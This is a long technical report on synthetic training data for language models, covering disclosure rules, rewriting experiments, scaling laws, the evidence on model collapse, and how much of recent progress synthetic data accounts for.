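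The template doesn't require providers to report the synthetic share of their training data. They report the size of the data only in broad ranges, and the top range for text begins at 10 trillion tokens. Trinity Large and DeepSeek-V4 would both fall into that range, although one trained on about twice as many tokens as the other. A provider could also list rephrased pages from a public dataset such as Nemotron-CC under public datasets instead of synthetic data, because it didn't generate them.

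California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data online. In it, developers must disclose whether they used synthetic data generation, and they may explain why. The law defines synthetic data generation as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. Rephrased web pages clearly fit that definition, but a model's attempts at problems during reinforcement learning fit it less well because they needn't resemble any source text.

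A developer could answer "yes" under both laws whether it had generated a few million synthetic tokens or 10 trillion. The compute total that EU guidelines require includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, but it would not show that portion unless it were broken down. Estimating how much synthetic data contributed to a model requires knowing how many distinct synthetic tokens were used, how many times and at which stage the model was trained on them, and which models generated them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to have published this information for any of their flagship models.

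## What controlled experiments show about training on synthetic data

Researchers test whether synthetic text improves a model by training otherwise identical models on different text and comparing the results. Knowing what share of a developer's training data is synthetic isn't enough to tell.

### The supply of human text

Developers generate text partly because good human text is limited. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the public stock of human-written text suitable for training is about 300 trillion tokens, and that developers would be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. In 2022, Epoch had expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. It moved the date mainly because later research had shown that well-filtered web pages make good training data and that models can usefully train on the same text several times.

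DeepSeek-V4's corpus of 32 trillion tokens and Qwen 3's of 36 trillion are each only about a tenth of that stock. The best text runs short sooner, because a strict quality filter discards most web pages.

The simplest way to keep training on limited text is to repeat it. Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to about four passes over a dataset are nearly as good as the same amount of new text, and that the value of further passes then falls towards zero. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026), Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues trained models repeatedly on 5 billion tokens of educational web pages and found that beyond about three passes, the models got worse at predicting other text. They measured this in *bits per byte*, a prediction error like log-perplexity but averaged over bytes, which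 makes it independent of the tokenizer.

### Rephrased pages and synthetic textbooks

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* compares the two main kinds of synthetic pretraining text, rephrased web pages and generated textbook chapters, under the same conditions. The baseline was unfiltered web pages from Common Crawl, and Mistral-7B produced the synthetic text by rephrasing such pages or writing the chapters. The researchers trained models of 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens, then measured how well each model predicted human-written English from 15 sources.

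| Training text | Result compared with web pages alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No faster |
| Textbooks only | Notably higher loss |
| One third rephrased, two thirds web | Same loss with 5 to 10 times less training, at larger data budgets |
| One third textbooks, two thirds web | Better after about 20 billion tokens, with a smaller advantage in larger models |

Common Crawl's word frequencies were the closest to those of the test text, so resemblance to the test text doesn't explain why the mixtures performed better. The synthetic text also had a slightly narrower vocabulary. The researchers suspect a trade-off between text quality and variety.

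The search for the best mixing ratio used about 400 more models. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%, while textbooks did best at under 5% in the smaller runs. The 30% figure is imprecise because this search tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between. The main experiments also tested 33%, which performed about as well as 67%.

The speed-up of 5 to 10 times also depends on a weak baseline. Unfiltered web pages include a lot of spam and boilerplate, so a rephrasing model can easily improve them. The calculation leaves out the compute used to generate the rephrased text.

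### BeyondWeb's 7.7-fold speed-up

*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* reports a similar speed-up in larger models. Its authors work at DatologyAI, which sells the data-curation platform that BeyondWeb is part of. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on 180 billion tokens and averaged each model's scores on 14 benchmarks. The model trained on BeyondWeb scored 63.7%, compared with 61.1% for one trained with NVIDIA's Nemotron synthetic text and 56.6% for one trained on RedPajama, an open web dataset with little filtering.

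BeyondWeb's model matched the final RedPajama score after 23.2 billion tokens (7.7 times faster) and the Nemotron score after 66.2 billion (2.7 times faster). The 7.7-fold speedup reflects both rewriting and choosing better pages, since BeyondWeb rewrites high-quality pages selected from another web dataset.

A smaller experiment helps separate the two effects. DatologyAI trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens each, varying what made up the second half.

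| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10 billion tokens of web text, read twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion tokens of web text, read once | 46.2% |
| 10 billion of web text, 10 billion of model-written continuations | 46.2% |
| 10 billion of good web text, 10 billion of summaries | 46.7% |
| 10 billion of good web text, 10 billion of rewritten poor pages | 48.6% |
| 10 billion of good web text, 10 billion of rewrites of the same pages | 49.2% |
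| BeyondWeb | 50.4% |

Doubling the human text added 0.7 points, while rewriting the same pages added 3.7. The rewrites introduced no new source pages, so the gain must have come from their form or from the rewriting model's own knowledge. Form is plausible because the benchmarks consist of short questions, which ordinary web pages rarely contain. But DatologyAI acknowledges that its continuation model had been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and may have added knowledge. A rewriting model could have done the same.

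### Getting more from a fixed corpus

A better test uses a generator that has learned almost nothing from outside the corpus. Yang and colleagues did this with Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining, which trains a model on pairs of related documents and has it write new ones. Compared with repeating the corpus, their method achieved up to 60% of the improvement that a model got from 20 times as much unique human text. Even a smaller figure would mean that a model can learn something from generated text that it doesn't learn from repetition.

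Roberts and colleagues found the same with a different method. For each model, they trained a rewriter of the same size on the same 5 billion tokens. They used only 4,000 example rewrites from a stronger model to teach it to follow instructions, so the rewriter could add little outside knowledge. They compared mixtures of human text and rewrites at equal total compute, including the compute used for rewriting.

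At every size from 550 million to 3 billion parameters, the best model trained on a mixture of human text and rewrites beat the best model trained on human text alone. With enough compute for 24 passes over the human text, the 3-billion-parameter model did best when 71% of its training tokens were rewrites. It trained on the human text almost five times and on about 58 billion tokens of rewrites once, equivalent to roughly twelve rewritten versions of the corpus. Its error was about 1.16 bits per byte, while the model that used the same compute to repeat the human text finished at 1.51, or 1.24 at its best saved checkpoint.

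Rewriting helped with mathematics and code at every budget, but on question-answering tests the 3-billion-parameter model did better with human text alone until the budget exceeded six passes.

### Prompts and generators

Niklaus and colleagues compared prompts, generators and source data in experiments that produced more than a trillion tokens. Tables, tutorials, FAQs and mathematics problems were better training data than well-filtered web pages and earlier synthetic datasets. The choice of human text to mix with them also made a considerable difference.

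Roberts and colleagues used these four formats and then tested each separately. Training with FAQ rewrites alone gave worse results than using the other three formats, at all ten mixing ratios. Tables alone did slightly better than the other three combined. Removing any one kind of line, such as lists or headings, worsened results on average, and removing prose worsened them most. Variety therefore seems to matter more than finding one ideal format.

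The studies disagree about how large the generator should be. Niklaus and colleagues found little benefit beyond 1 billion parameters, and DatologyAI found that gains flattened after 3 billion. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced better training text than a 3-billion-parameter one. A 70-billion-parameter version was no better, and its encyclopedia-style rewrites were worse.

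The share of rewritten text in the training data may explain some of this disagreement. Roberts and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on text from rewriters of 550 million and 3 billion parameters. The smaller rewriter gave slightly better results when rewrites made up 13% of the data, but the larger one was better by 0.069 bits per byte when the data was all rewrites. A model also trained on plenty of human text presumably depends less on the quality of the rewrites. That can't explain why the 8-billion-parameter Llama beat the smaller one, though, because the synthetic share never exceeded 20% in that test.

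None of these studies found that rephrasing needs a very large generator, which keeps the method affordable.

### What a paraphrased token is worth

A *scaling law* is a formula, fitted to many small training runs, that predicts the loss of a larger one. The usual form, from *Chinchilla*, is

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data. The formula assumes that every token is new.

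Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, extend it to text that a developer repeats or paraphrases:

L = E + A / N^α + B / (D + η × D′)^β.

D now counts only fresh human tokens, and D′ counts the additional tokens derived from them. The factor η is the value of a derived token compared with a fresh one. At 1 it is just as useful, and at 0 it is worthless. They found that η falls as derived tokens accumulate:

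η = (c / r) × (1 − e^(−r/c)), with r = D′ / D.

Here r is the number of derived tokens per fresh token. The ceiling c is the most that derived text can ever add, as a multiple of the fresh text. It depends on the size of the model and on how much fresh text the model has:

c = K × (D / N)^ρ × N^σ.

They fitted K, ρ and σ separately for repetition and paraphrasing. Both exponents are negative, so derived text adds less when the model is larger or is trained on more fresh text.

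For a 600-million-parameter model with 12 billion fresh tokens, or 20 per parameter, the fitted ceiling for repetition is about 4, so even endless repetition would be worth no more than about 48 billion fresh tokens. Three extra passes give 4 × (1 − e^(−0.75)), or about 2.1, so 36 billion repeated tokens are worth about 25 billion fresh ones. The table gives the ceilings at the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, calculated from the fitted values.

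| Model size | Ceiling for repetition | Ceiling for paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 11 | 18 |
| 600 million | 4 | 0.7 |
| 7 billion (extrapolated) | 1.5 | 0.03 |

Paraphrasing works better than repetition in very small models but much worse in larger ones. Qin and colleagues conclude that paraphrasing becomes ineffective in models with 7 billion parameters or more.

That conclusion may not hold for much larger models, because the largest one they trained had 600 million parameters. When they fitted the law to models of 14 and 30 million parameters and used it to predict the results for larger ones, the typical error was about 8% of the loss, which is bigger than many of the differences between datasets in these experiments. They also leave out the compute for generating paraphrases, and including it would make paraphrasing look even worse.

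### A scaling law that includes the cost of rewriting

Roberts and colleagues use a different extension:

L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T).

D counts all training tokens again. R is the share of them that are rewrites, and T is the amount of unique human text available. The remaining loss, E, now depends on the mixture:

E(R) = E₀ − λₙ ln(1 − (1 − ρₙ)R) − λₛ ln(ρₛ + (1 − ρₛ)R).

E₀ is a constant. The first logarithm is the harm from removing human text, and the second is the benefit of adding rewrites. λₙ and λₛ are the weights on the parts of the test text that human text and rewrites, respectively, cover better. ρₙ and ρₛ measure how well the other source covers each part. The best mixture therefore depends on the test text as well as the training text.

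The last term is a penalty for repetition:

F = P × (1 − R)^s × ((1 − R)D / T − 1).

The fraction (1 − R)D / T is the number of passes over the human text. The penalty is zero up to one pass and grows with each further pass. P sets the size of the penalty, and s sets how quickly rewrites reduce it.

Total compute is

C = 6 × N × D + 4 × Nᵣ × R × D,

where Nᵣ is the number of parameters in the rewriter. The approximation used earlier for generation counted only the writing of new tokens, at 2 FLOP per parameter. Roberts and colleagues charge another 2 for reading the source, which they assume is as long as the rewrite. They don't charge for training the rewriter.

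Researchers fitted a scaling law to runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, using FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages, and rewrites generated by the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2. The law predicted that a mix with 32% rewrites would be best at 10²² FLOP. They then trained four models with 21.9 billion parameters on 76 billion tokens each. The errors were 1.061 bits per byte with no rewrites, 0.983 with 32%, 0.988 with 50% and 1.052 with rewrites alone. The error at 32% was within 1.1% of the prediction, although the run used 33 times as much compute as the largest run used to fit the law.

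The 32% model also predicted text better on 10 of 16 test sources than the instruction-tuned SmolLM2 that wrote its rewrites, despite using about a tenth of the training compute. A rewriter's ability therefore doesn't set a hard limit on the ability of a model trained on its rewrites, at least when that model is also trained on human text.

### When rewriting pays

Dividing the cost of rewriting by the cost of training gives

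extra compute = ⅔ × R × Nᵣ / N.

Rewriting takes a lot of compute when the rewriter is larger than the model in training, and little when it is much smaller. To decide whether rewriting is worthwhile, a developer has to compare its benefit with that of using the same compute on more human text. The table shows this comparison, calculated with the fitted law in bits per byte, for models with 0.55 billion and 22.4 billion parameters.

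| Training compute | Share rewritten | Extra compute | Gain from rewriting | Gain from more human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 10% | 21% | 0.076 | 0.011 |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 32% | 66% | 0.082 | 0.030 |
| 10²² FLOP | 10% | 0.5% | 0.076 | 0.0001 |
| 10²² FLOP | 32% | 1.6% | 0.082 | 0.0005 |

Rewriting gives a net gain in all four cases. At the smaller budget, rewriting 10% of the text gives a larger net gain than rewriting 32% (0.065 against 0.052). At the larger budget, the downside almost disappears and 32% is slightly better. Rewriting 10% achieves more than 90% of the gain, so the exact ratio matters much less than including some rewrites.

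Rewriting can stop being worth the compute when the human text is better. Roberts and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with DCLM, a stronger web dataset. The best share of rewrites fell to about 8%, and the gain shrank to 0.006 bits per byte. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, using the compute for those rewrites to train on more human text would gain about 0.009, so rewriting wouldn't be worthwhile. At 10²² FLOP, the same share of rewrites would add only about 0.4% to the compute, so even this small gain would far exceed the gain from using that compute on more human text.

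A larger generator also increases the compute required. If a 70-billion-parameter model did the rewriting for the 22.4-billion-parameter run, a 32% share of rewritten text would add 67% to the compute instead of 1.6%.

### Why the two laws disagree

Qin and colleagues expect paraphrasing to stop helping at 7 billion parameters, but Roberts and colleagues measured a clear benefit at 22 billion. Both groups used SmolLM2 as the rewriter, with similar formats, so the rewriter is unlikely to explain the difference.

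In Qin and colleagues' law, η can't exceed 1, so a paraphrase is never worth more than a new human document. Roberts and colleagues' formula, however, allows rewrites to lower the remaining loss, so a rewritten token can be worth more than a fresh one.

The choice of test text probably matters even more. Qin and colleagues tested their models on held-out documents from the same collection as the training text. For such a test, Roberts and colleagues' theory predicts that the best share of rewrites is zero when human text is plentiful. But Roberts and colleagues tested on 16 varied sources, including code and social media, while their training text was all educational web pages. Rewrites could therefore fill gaps that more pages of the same kind would not.

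The results by source support this explanation. A third of the 22-billion-parameter model's average improvement came from programming languages, where the error fell from 1.106 to 0.694. Programming languages, three social-media sources and RedPajama together account for about 80% of the improvement. The error fell by about 1% on Wikipedia and didn't fall at all on C4, a collection of ordinary web pages. Accuracy on question answering was 62.2% with 32% rewrites and 61.9% without rewrites.

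The improvement of 0.078 is therefore good evidence that rewriting helps to correct a narrow dataset, but not that it improves capability in general. A developer whose corpus already includes plenty of code, mathematics and conversation should expect a smaller improvement.

### From small models to the frontier

The largest of these runs used about 10²² FLOP, ten thousand times less than the 10²⁶ FLOP of the largest runs in 2025. Extrapolating that far requires knowing whether the benefit of synthetic data changes with scale, and the studies' results conflict on this.

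BeyondWeb's lead over RedPajama was steady, at 6.7, 7.3 and 7.1 points for models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues also found that the benefit of a given mixture stayed nearly constant across a 3,333-fold range of compute. But *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found that larger models tolerated less synthetic text, and Qin and colleagues found that paraphrases lost value quickly as models grew. The studies that found a steady benefit used larger models, but their human-text baselines were also narrower or less carefully filtered.

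Small differences in the fitted curve lead to very different predictions at frontier scale. In one fit by Roberts and colleagues, a model trained only on human text at 10²² FLOP needs 5 times as many tokens to match the best mixture. Another fit gives 12 times, with a 95% interval from 6 to 45. Both imply that above some amount of compute, human text alone can never match the best mixture, but one puts that threshold at 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and the other at 1.75 × 10²⁴. The predictions also apply only to FineWeb-Edu, which no frontier developer would use as its entire corpus.

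The multiples are large partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows. By the same law, ten times as much compute removes only about 22% of the avoidable loss. A modest improvement in data can therefore greatly reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss without making the finished model much better.

These experiments also stop after pretraining. Question-and-answer rewrites teach part of what supervised fine-tuning would teach later, so the benchmark gain from rewriting might shrink after fine-tuning. To measure how much remains, researchers would have to apply the same post-training to models pretrained with and without rewrites, then test them again.

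## Whether training on model output degrades later models

The case for continued fast progress holds only if training on model output doesn't make later models worse. Some researchers expect *model collapse*, in which each model trains on the previous model's output and quality and variety decline with each generation.

### The case for collapse

The argument has three premises.

1. **A model's output under-represents rare cases.** Any finite sample misses some of them by chance, and a model that favours probable wording misses more.
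2. **The next model learns from that output instead of human text.**
3. **The errors compound.** A generation can't recover what the previous one lost, and it adds losses of its own.

*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a die. Suppose someone rolls it ten times, never gets a 2, and reweights the die to match those rolls. The reweighted die can never show a 2. The chance of missing a 2 in ten rolls is about 16%, and the chance of missing at least one of the six numbers is about 73%.

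### The 2024 experiment

The best-known evidence comes from *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (*Nature*, 2024). They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data. They attribute collapse to sampling error, models that are too simple to represent the data, and training procedures that don't find the best fit.

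The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on a set of Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model each block of 64 tokens from the training set and had it write the next 64. This produced an artificial dataset of the same size, which they used to fine-tune the next model. They continued for nine generations and ran the experiment five times.

Fine-tuning on the human text lowered the model's perplexity on test articles from 115 to 34. When later generations were trained without human text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, which would put it at about 54 to 62. That is much worse than the first fine-tuned model but still far better than no fine-tuning. In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, and the degradation was minor. In one example from the *Nature* paper, the ninth-generation model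 answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails.

The design of Shumailov and colleagues' experiment made collapse likely. The models generated text with beam search, which compares several continuations and keeps the most probable, so they dropped unusual wording even where they had learned it. The researchers also did not filter the output. To test whether repeated phrases caused the collapse, they penalised repetition, but this made the later models even worse.

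### How fast a normal distribution collapses

The simplest case needs no language model. Draw 100 samples from a normal distribution, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw 100 samples from the fit, and repeat. The usual fit estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample mean. Because the sample mean lies closer to the samples than the true mean does, this estimate is too low by a factor of 1 − 1/100 on average. The expected variance after k generations is therefore

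expected variance = 0.99^k × original variance.

It shrinks by 1% a generation and is down to about 37% after 100.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant, but it doesn't prevent collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) uses this corrected estimate and proves that the variance of any single chain of models still tends to zero. A typical chain loses about 1% of its variance each generation, while a few chains with very large variance keep the average up.

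Suresh and colleagues also studied how long a word survives when each model learns only word frequencies. If the word occurs m times in the original text, the chance that it is still in use after k generations is at least

1 − e^(−m/k).

A word that occurs 1,000 times has a better than 99.99% chance of surviving 100 generations. For a word that occurs ten times, the formula gives a lower bound of only about 10%. Collapse from sampling error alone is therefore slow for common material, and language models have been through far fewer than 100 generations. Real models also have the other errors that Shumailov and colleagues list, so they could degrade faster.

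### Replacing human text or keeping it

In practice, developers don't throw away their human text when they generate synthetic text, so the second premise fails. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) uses linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs, to compare discarding earlier data with keeping it.

The first model learns from T real examples. Its expected error, beyond the noise that no model could predict, is

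E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The model then labels T examples for the next generation, with fresh noise added. If each new dataset replaces the last, the error after n generations is

Eₙ = n × E₁.

If every generation instead trains on the real data and all the synthetic data so far, the error is

Eₙ = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × E₁.

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The noise added in generation i affects only 1/i of the data at that point, and squaring the error turns that into 1/i², so each generation adds less than the one before.

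The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

| Training data | After 10 generations | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic set only | 10 | 100 |
| Newest synthetic set only, as large as the accumulated data | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Real data and all synthetic sets | 1.55 | 1.63 |

A larger synthetic dataset slows the growth of the error, but only keeping the real data puts a limit on it.

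The theorem makes strong assumptions, none of which describes a language model. The true relationship is linear, so the model can represent it exactly. The inputs are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance, and every generation reuses the same ones. The noise is normal with constant variance, T is at least d + 2, and each generation adds the same amount of data, weighted equally. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the limit to a large family of statistical models, including logistic regression, when datasets are large. Dey and Donoho point out that real data makes up only 1/n of the total by generation n. In the hundredth generation, 1% of the data is real and the limit still holds.

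Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested small language models on TinyStories, a set of children's stories. A model with 9 million parameters had a loss of 1.82 in the first generation. By the fourth, the loss was 2.39 when new stories replaced the old ones and 1.74 when they were added to them. Training on an all-synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one gave 2.18. When the models were made to favour probable words more strongly, replacement did much worse, with a loss of 5.82, but accumulation still gave 1.75.

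The slight improvement under accumulation may only reflect longer training, since those models trained on four times as much text. The "real" stories were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment used no human text. The experiment is still good evidence that keeping the original data matters. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) similarly summarises later research as finding that collapse is inevitable under replacement, while models stay stable in the long run under accumulation.

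### Fresh human text and verifiers

New human text helps even if developers discard the old. In the normal-distribution example, suppose 10 of the 100 samples in each generation come from the original distribution. The expected variance then levels off at about 95% of its original value instead of shrinking towards zero. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites research that found that adding new real data in every round also prevented collapse in generative models.

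A verifier weakens the third premise because it removes many errors before the next model can learn them. If 10% of a model's answers are wrong, and a verifier accepts 95% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones, only about 0.6% of the accepted answers will be wrong. R1-Zero, for example, made a fivefold gain in competition mathematics by training on its own checked attempts.

But a verifier can't restore rare cases that the model never produces, and filtering with one may make the data less varied. If a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, 16 attempts at each give about 14 accepted solutions to the easy problem and fewer than two to the hard one. A developer can correct this by keeping the same number of solutions to each problem, as long as the model solves the hard one at all.

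### When more data stops helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that mixing in real data isn't enough. They also analyse linear regression, but in their version a fixed share p of the examples follows a slightly wrong rule. With n examples in total, and n much larger than d, the error is roughly

E = σ²d/n + p²c²,

where c² measures how far the wrong rule is from the right one. More data shrinks the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. The student thus inherits part of its teacher's error, and no amount of further data of the same mixture removes it.

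Dohmatob and colleagues warn that even 1% of synthetic data can have this effect. That is true in their model, but the effect would be small, since the formula gives a remaining error of c²/10,000. At 30%, the error is 0.09c², or 900 times larger. So the warning is much more serious for a developer who generates a third of a corpus than for one whose web pages contain a little stray chatbot text.

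This result conflicts less with the accumulation theorem than it seems to. Under that theorem, too, the error never falls below the first model's, even after a hundred generations of synthetic data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use "collapse" only when the error grows without limit, while Dohmatob and colleagues use it when more data stops helping. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports the complaint that researchers use the term for several distinct failures.

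Both theorems assume that the real data already matches the test data perfectly, which rules out any benefit from synthetic data. Dohmatob and colleagues define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from the test data's. By that definition, human-written recipes would be synthetic if the test were computer code. Whether the result applies to a language model therefore depends on whether the generated text matches the intended use better or worse than the human text around it, and a rewritten web page may well match it better.

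In one study, researchers trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on simple stories, had it generate more, and trained models of the same size on mixtures of the original and synthetic stories. Even moderate shares of synthetic stories slowed the fall in loss. The researchers expected the loss to level off eventually but did not observe this. The generator was no better than the models trained on its output and had no source text to rewrite, so its stories added little to the original data.

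*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion using a simple statistical model of language. In that model, training on synthetic data alone always leads to collapse. When real data is included, the synthetic data must still be limited to keep later models close to the original distribution.

### Variety that average loss can hide

Accumulation may also preserve average quality while reducing variety. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces and added each generation's output to the original photographs. The error rose slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses. The model could still reproduce glasses when given a photograph of someone wearing them, but it rarely generated them unprompted.

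A language model could lose rare material in the same way without much effect on its average loss. If 1% of the test tokens concern obscure subjects, and the loss on those tokens doubles from 2 to 4, the average rises by only 0.02. A small improvement on the other 99% would hide that increase. This is probably the most important weakness in the evidence that synthetic data is harmless, since most experiments report an average loss or scores on common benchmarks.

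### Tests at larger scale

The theorems and early experiments used regression or very small models. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports larger training runs, which give mixed evidence on the earlier work's predictions. Generated textbooks led to higher loss, as predicted, but the researchers detected no degradation from rephrased web pages and foresaw none at larger scales.

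The researchers also estimated the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. This floor was lower for every mixture, including those with textbooks, than for web text alone. It would have been higher if synthetic text always added an error that larger models and more data could not remove. However, the floor is an extrapolation, and the baseline was again unfiltered web pages.

Roberts and colleagues (2026) found that rewritten text also improved much larger models. Both studies cover a single generation, so they test whether synthetic text harms the next model but not whether the harm grows over successive generations. No controlled test over many generations appears to have been published at this scale.

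Developers are already running an uncontrolled experiment on whether training on model output degrades later models. For example, Qwen3-32B, which by Tramel's account was itself trained on synthetic text, wrote part of K2-Horizon's mathematics data. That part is therefore at least two steps removed from purely human text. Frontier models as a whole have kept improving while these chains of models trained on other models' output have grown longer. This rules out rapid, general collapse under current practices, but other improvements could be hiding slower losses.

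Vintage Data dismisses much of the academic debate as based on "dated and rudimentary data pipelines". This comes from an interested party, but it is a fair criticism of experiments that used unfiltered output and discarded the original text. It doesn't address the concern about rare material, which even a well-designed pipeline could lose.

### AI text on the open web

A developer that generates its own data knows which documents are synthetic, which model wrote them and from what sources. It can check them, limit their share of the training data and remove them if they harm the model. It can do little of this with unlabelled AI text from a web crawl.

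The web now contains a lot of AI-generated text. *Future of AI Models* (2025) cites a 2025 study by Ahrefs, a search-marketing company, which found that 74.2% of newly published web pages contained AI-generated material. It also cites an estimate by Spennemann that 30% to 40% of the active web corpus is synthetic. The Ahrefs figure is not a share of text, because it includes pages with only one generated paragraph. If AI wrote half the text on the pages Ahrefs counted, about 37% of new web text would be synthetic. Both estimates also depend on telling AI text from human text, which is difficult, especially after a person has edited it.

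The model-written text that people post comes from many developers' models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studies this situation. An error peculiar to one model may matter little in this mixture, but habits that the models share would reinforce one another. People also filter the text weakly by choosing what to post, though they may choose it because it is persuasive or cheap rather than accurate.

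New text on the web adds to old text more than it replaces it, because old pages and archived crawls remain available. Shumailov and colleagues expect developers who collected text before AI writing became common to have a "first mover advantage". Public archives such as Common Crawl reduce that advantage, since newcomers can still download the older pages.

Archives don't cover events that happened after they were made, so developers need recent pages for those, and on a little-covered subject the generated pages may outnumber the human ones. If a model makes a mistake and websites repeat it, the next model's training data could contain the mistake more often than the correct account. Accidental collapse is most plausible on these recent, little-covered subjects, and a benchmark of well-known facts or competition mathematics would be unlikely to detect it.

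## How much of the progress synthetic data explains

Frontier models have kept improving while developers trained them on more and more model-written text. Developers changed many other things in the same years, so this trend alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the text.

### What a share would mean

Synthetic data's share of a gain is

share = (actual capability − capability without synthetic data) / (actual capability − capability at the start).

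Benchmarks give rough values for the starting and actual capabilities. No leading developer appears to have trained a version of its model without synthetic data, and the capability of that version would depend on what the developer did instead. A developer that used the saved compute for longer training and put the saved effort into licensed books would lose less capability than one that only deleted the generated text.

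At least six other causes compete for the credit, and each overlaps with synthetic data.

| Cause | What changes | Overlap with synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers use more FLOP | Some of the compute generates text |
| Architecture and optimisers | Model design, and the rule for adjusting parameters | Efficient models generate text more cheaply |
| Data selection | Which human text enters the corpus | Rewriting often starts from selected pages |
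| Human expert data | Specialists write problems and answers | Models write further attempts at the same problems |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for successful attempts | The attempts are synthetic data |
| Compute at answering time | Models write longer working | They learned to do so largely from model-written working |

Because of these overlaps, the shares can add up to more than 100%. The best score on Epoch's capability index rose by about 48 points between GPT-4 and November 2026. Suppose it would have risen by only 14 points without synthetic data and only 19 without reinforcement learning (both figures are invented). Synthetic data's share would then be 71% and reinforcement learning's 60%. The two shares add up to 131% because much of the gain needed both.

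In Patel and Han's small-model experiment, the gains from better data and better training recipes overlapped. Multiplying the 12-fold gain from data by the 3.7-fold gain from recipes gives 44, but the measured joint gain was about 15-fold (1.57 times a year for six years). Crediting data first with its full 12-fold gain leaves a factor of 1.25 for recipes, so data's share of the joint gain is 92% on a logarithmic scale. Crediting recipes first with their full 3.7-fold gain leaves a factor of about 4 for data, a share of 52%.

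A *Shapley value* averages the shares from every possible order, which gives data a single share of 72% here. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes using this method to divide progress in image recognition among algorithms, compute and data. The method's shares always add up to 100%, but weighting the orders equally is a convention. The method also needs a result for every combination of causes, which would mean 2⁷, or 128, results for synthetic data and the six causes in the table.

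How much progress synthetic data explains also depends on how the term is defined. OpenAI's o1 scored about 15 index points above GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss. If a model's own attempts during reinforcement learning count as synthetic data, nearly all of that gain depended on it, but if only rewritten pretraining text counts, none of the gain in this comparison is attributable to it.

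### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Most attempts to divide up progress start by separating training compute from everything else. Researchers usually call everything else algorithmic progress, or software progress, although it includes better data. They measure it by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same performance. If a new method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to match what an old method achieved with 3 × 10²⁴, *algorithmic efficiency* has tripled.

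One way to estimate the yearly rate is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and fit a line through them. The alternative is a statistical model of many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, added the passage of time to a scaling law. In simplified form, it is

L = E + A / (N × e^(at))^α + B / (D × e^(bt))^β,

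where t is the time in years, and a and b are the yearly rates at which parameters and training tokens become more effective. A developer can then reach the same loss each year with fewer parameters and fewer tokens, and the compute it needs falls by a factor of e^(a+b). Their estimate was about 3 times a year, so a + b is about 1.1.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is at the other extreme. MIRI, which studies risks from advanced AI, fitted a line through the most compute-efficient models of 2023 to 2025.

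| Estimate | Models covered | Yearly fall in the compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models with public recipes and data, 2019 to 2025 | 1.6 times |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times (95% interval 1.5 to 64) |
| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pretraining | 6 times by the main method, 10 or 20 by others |
| MIRI | Post-training included, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times |

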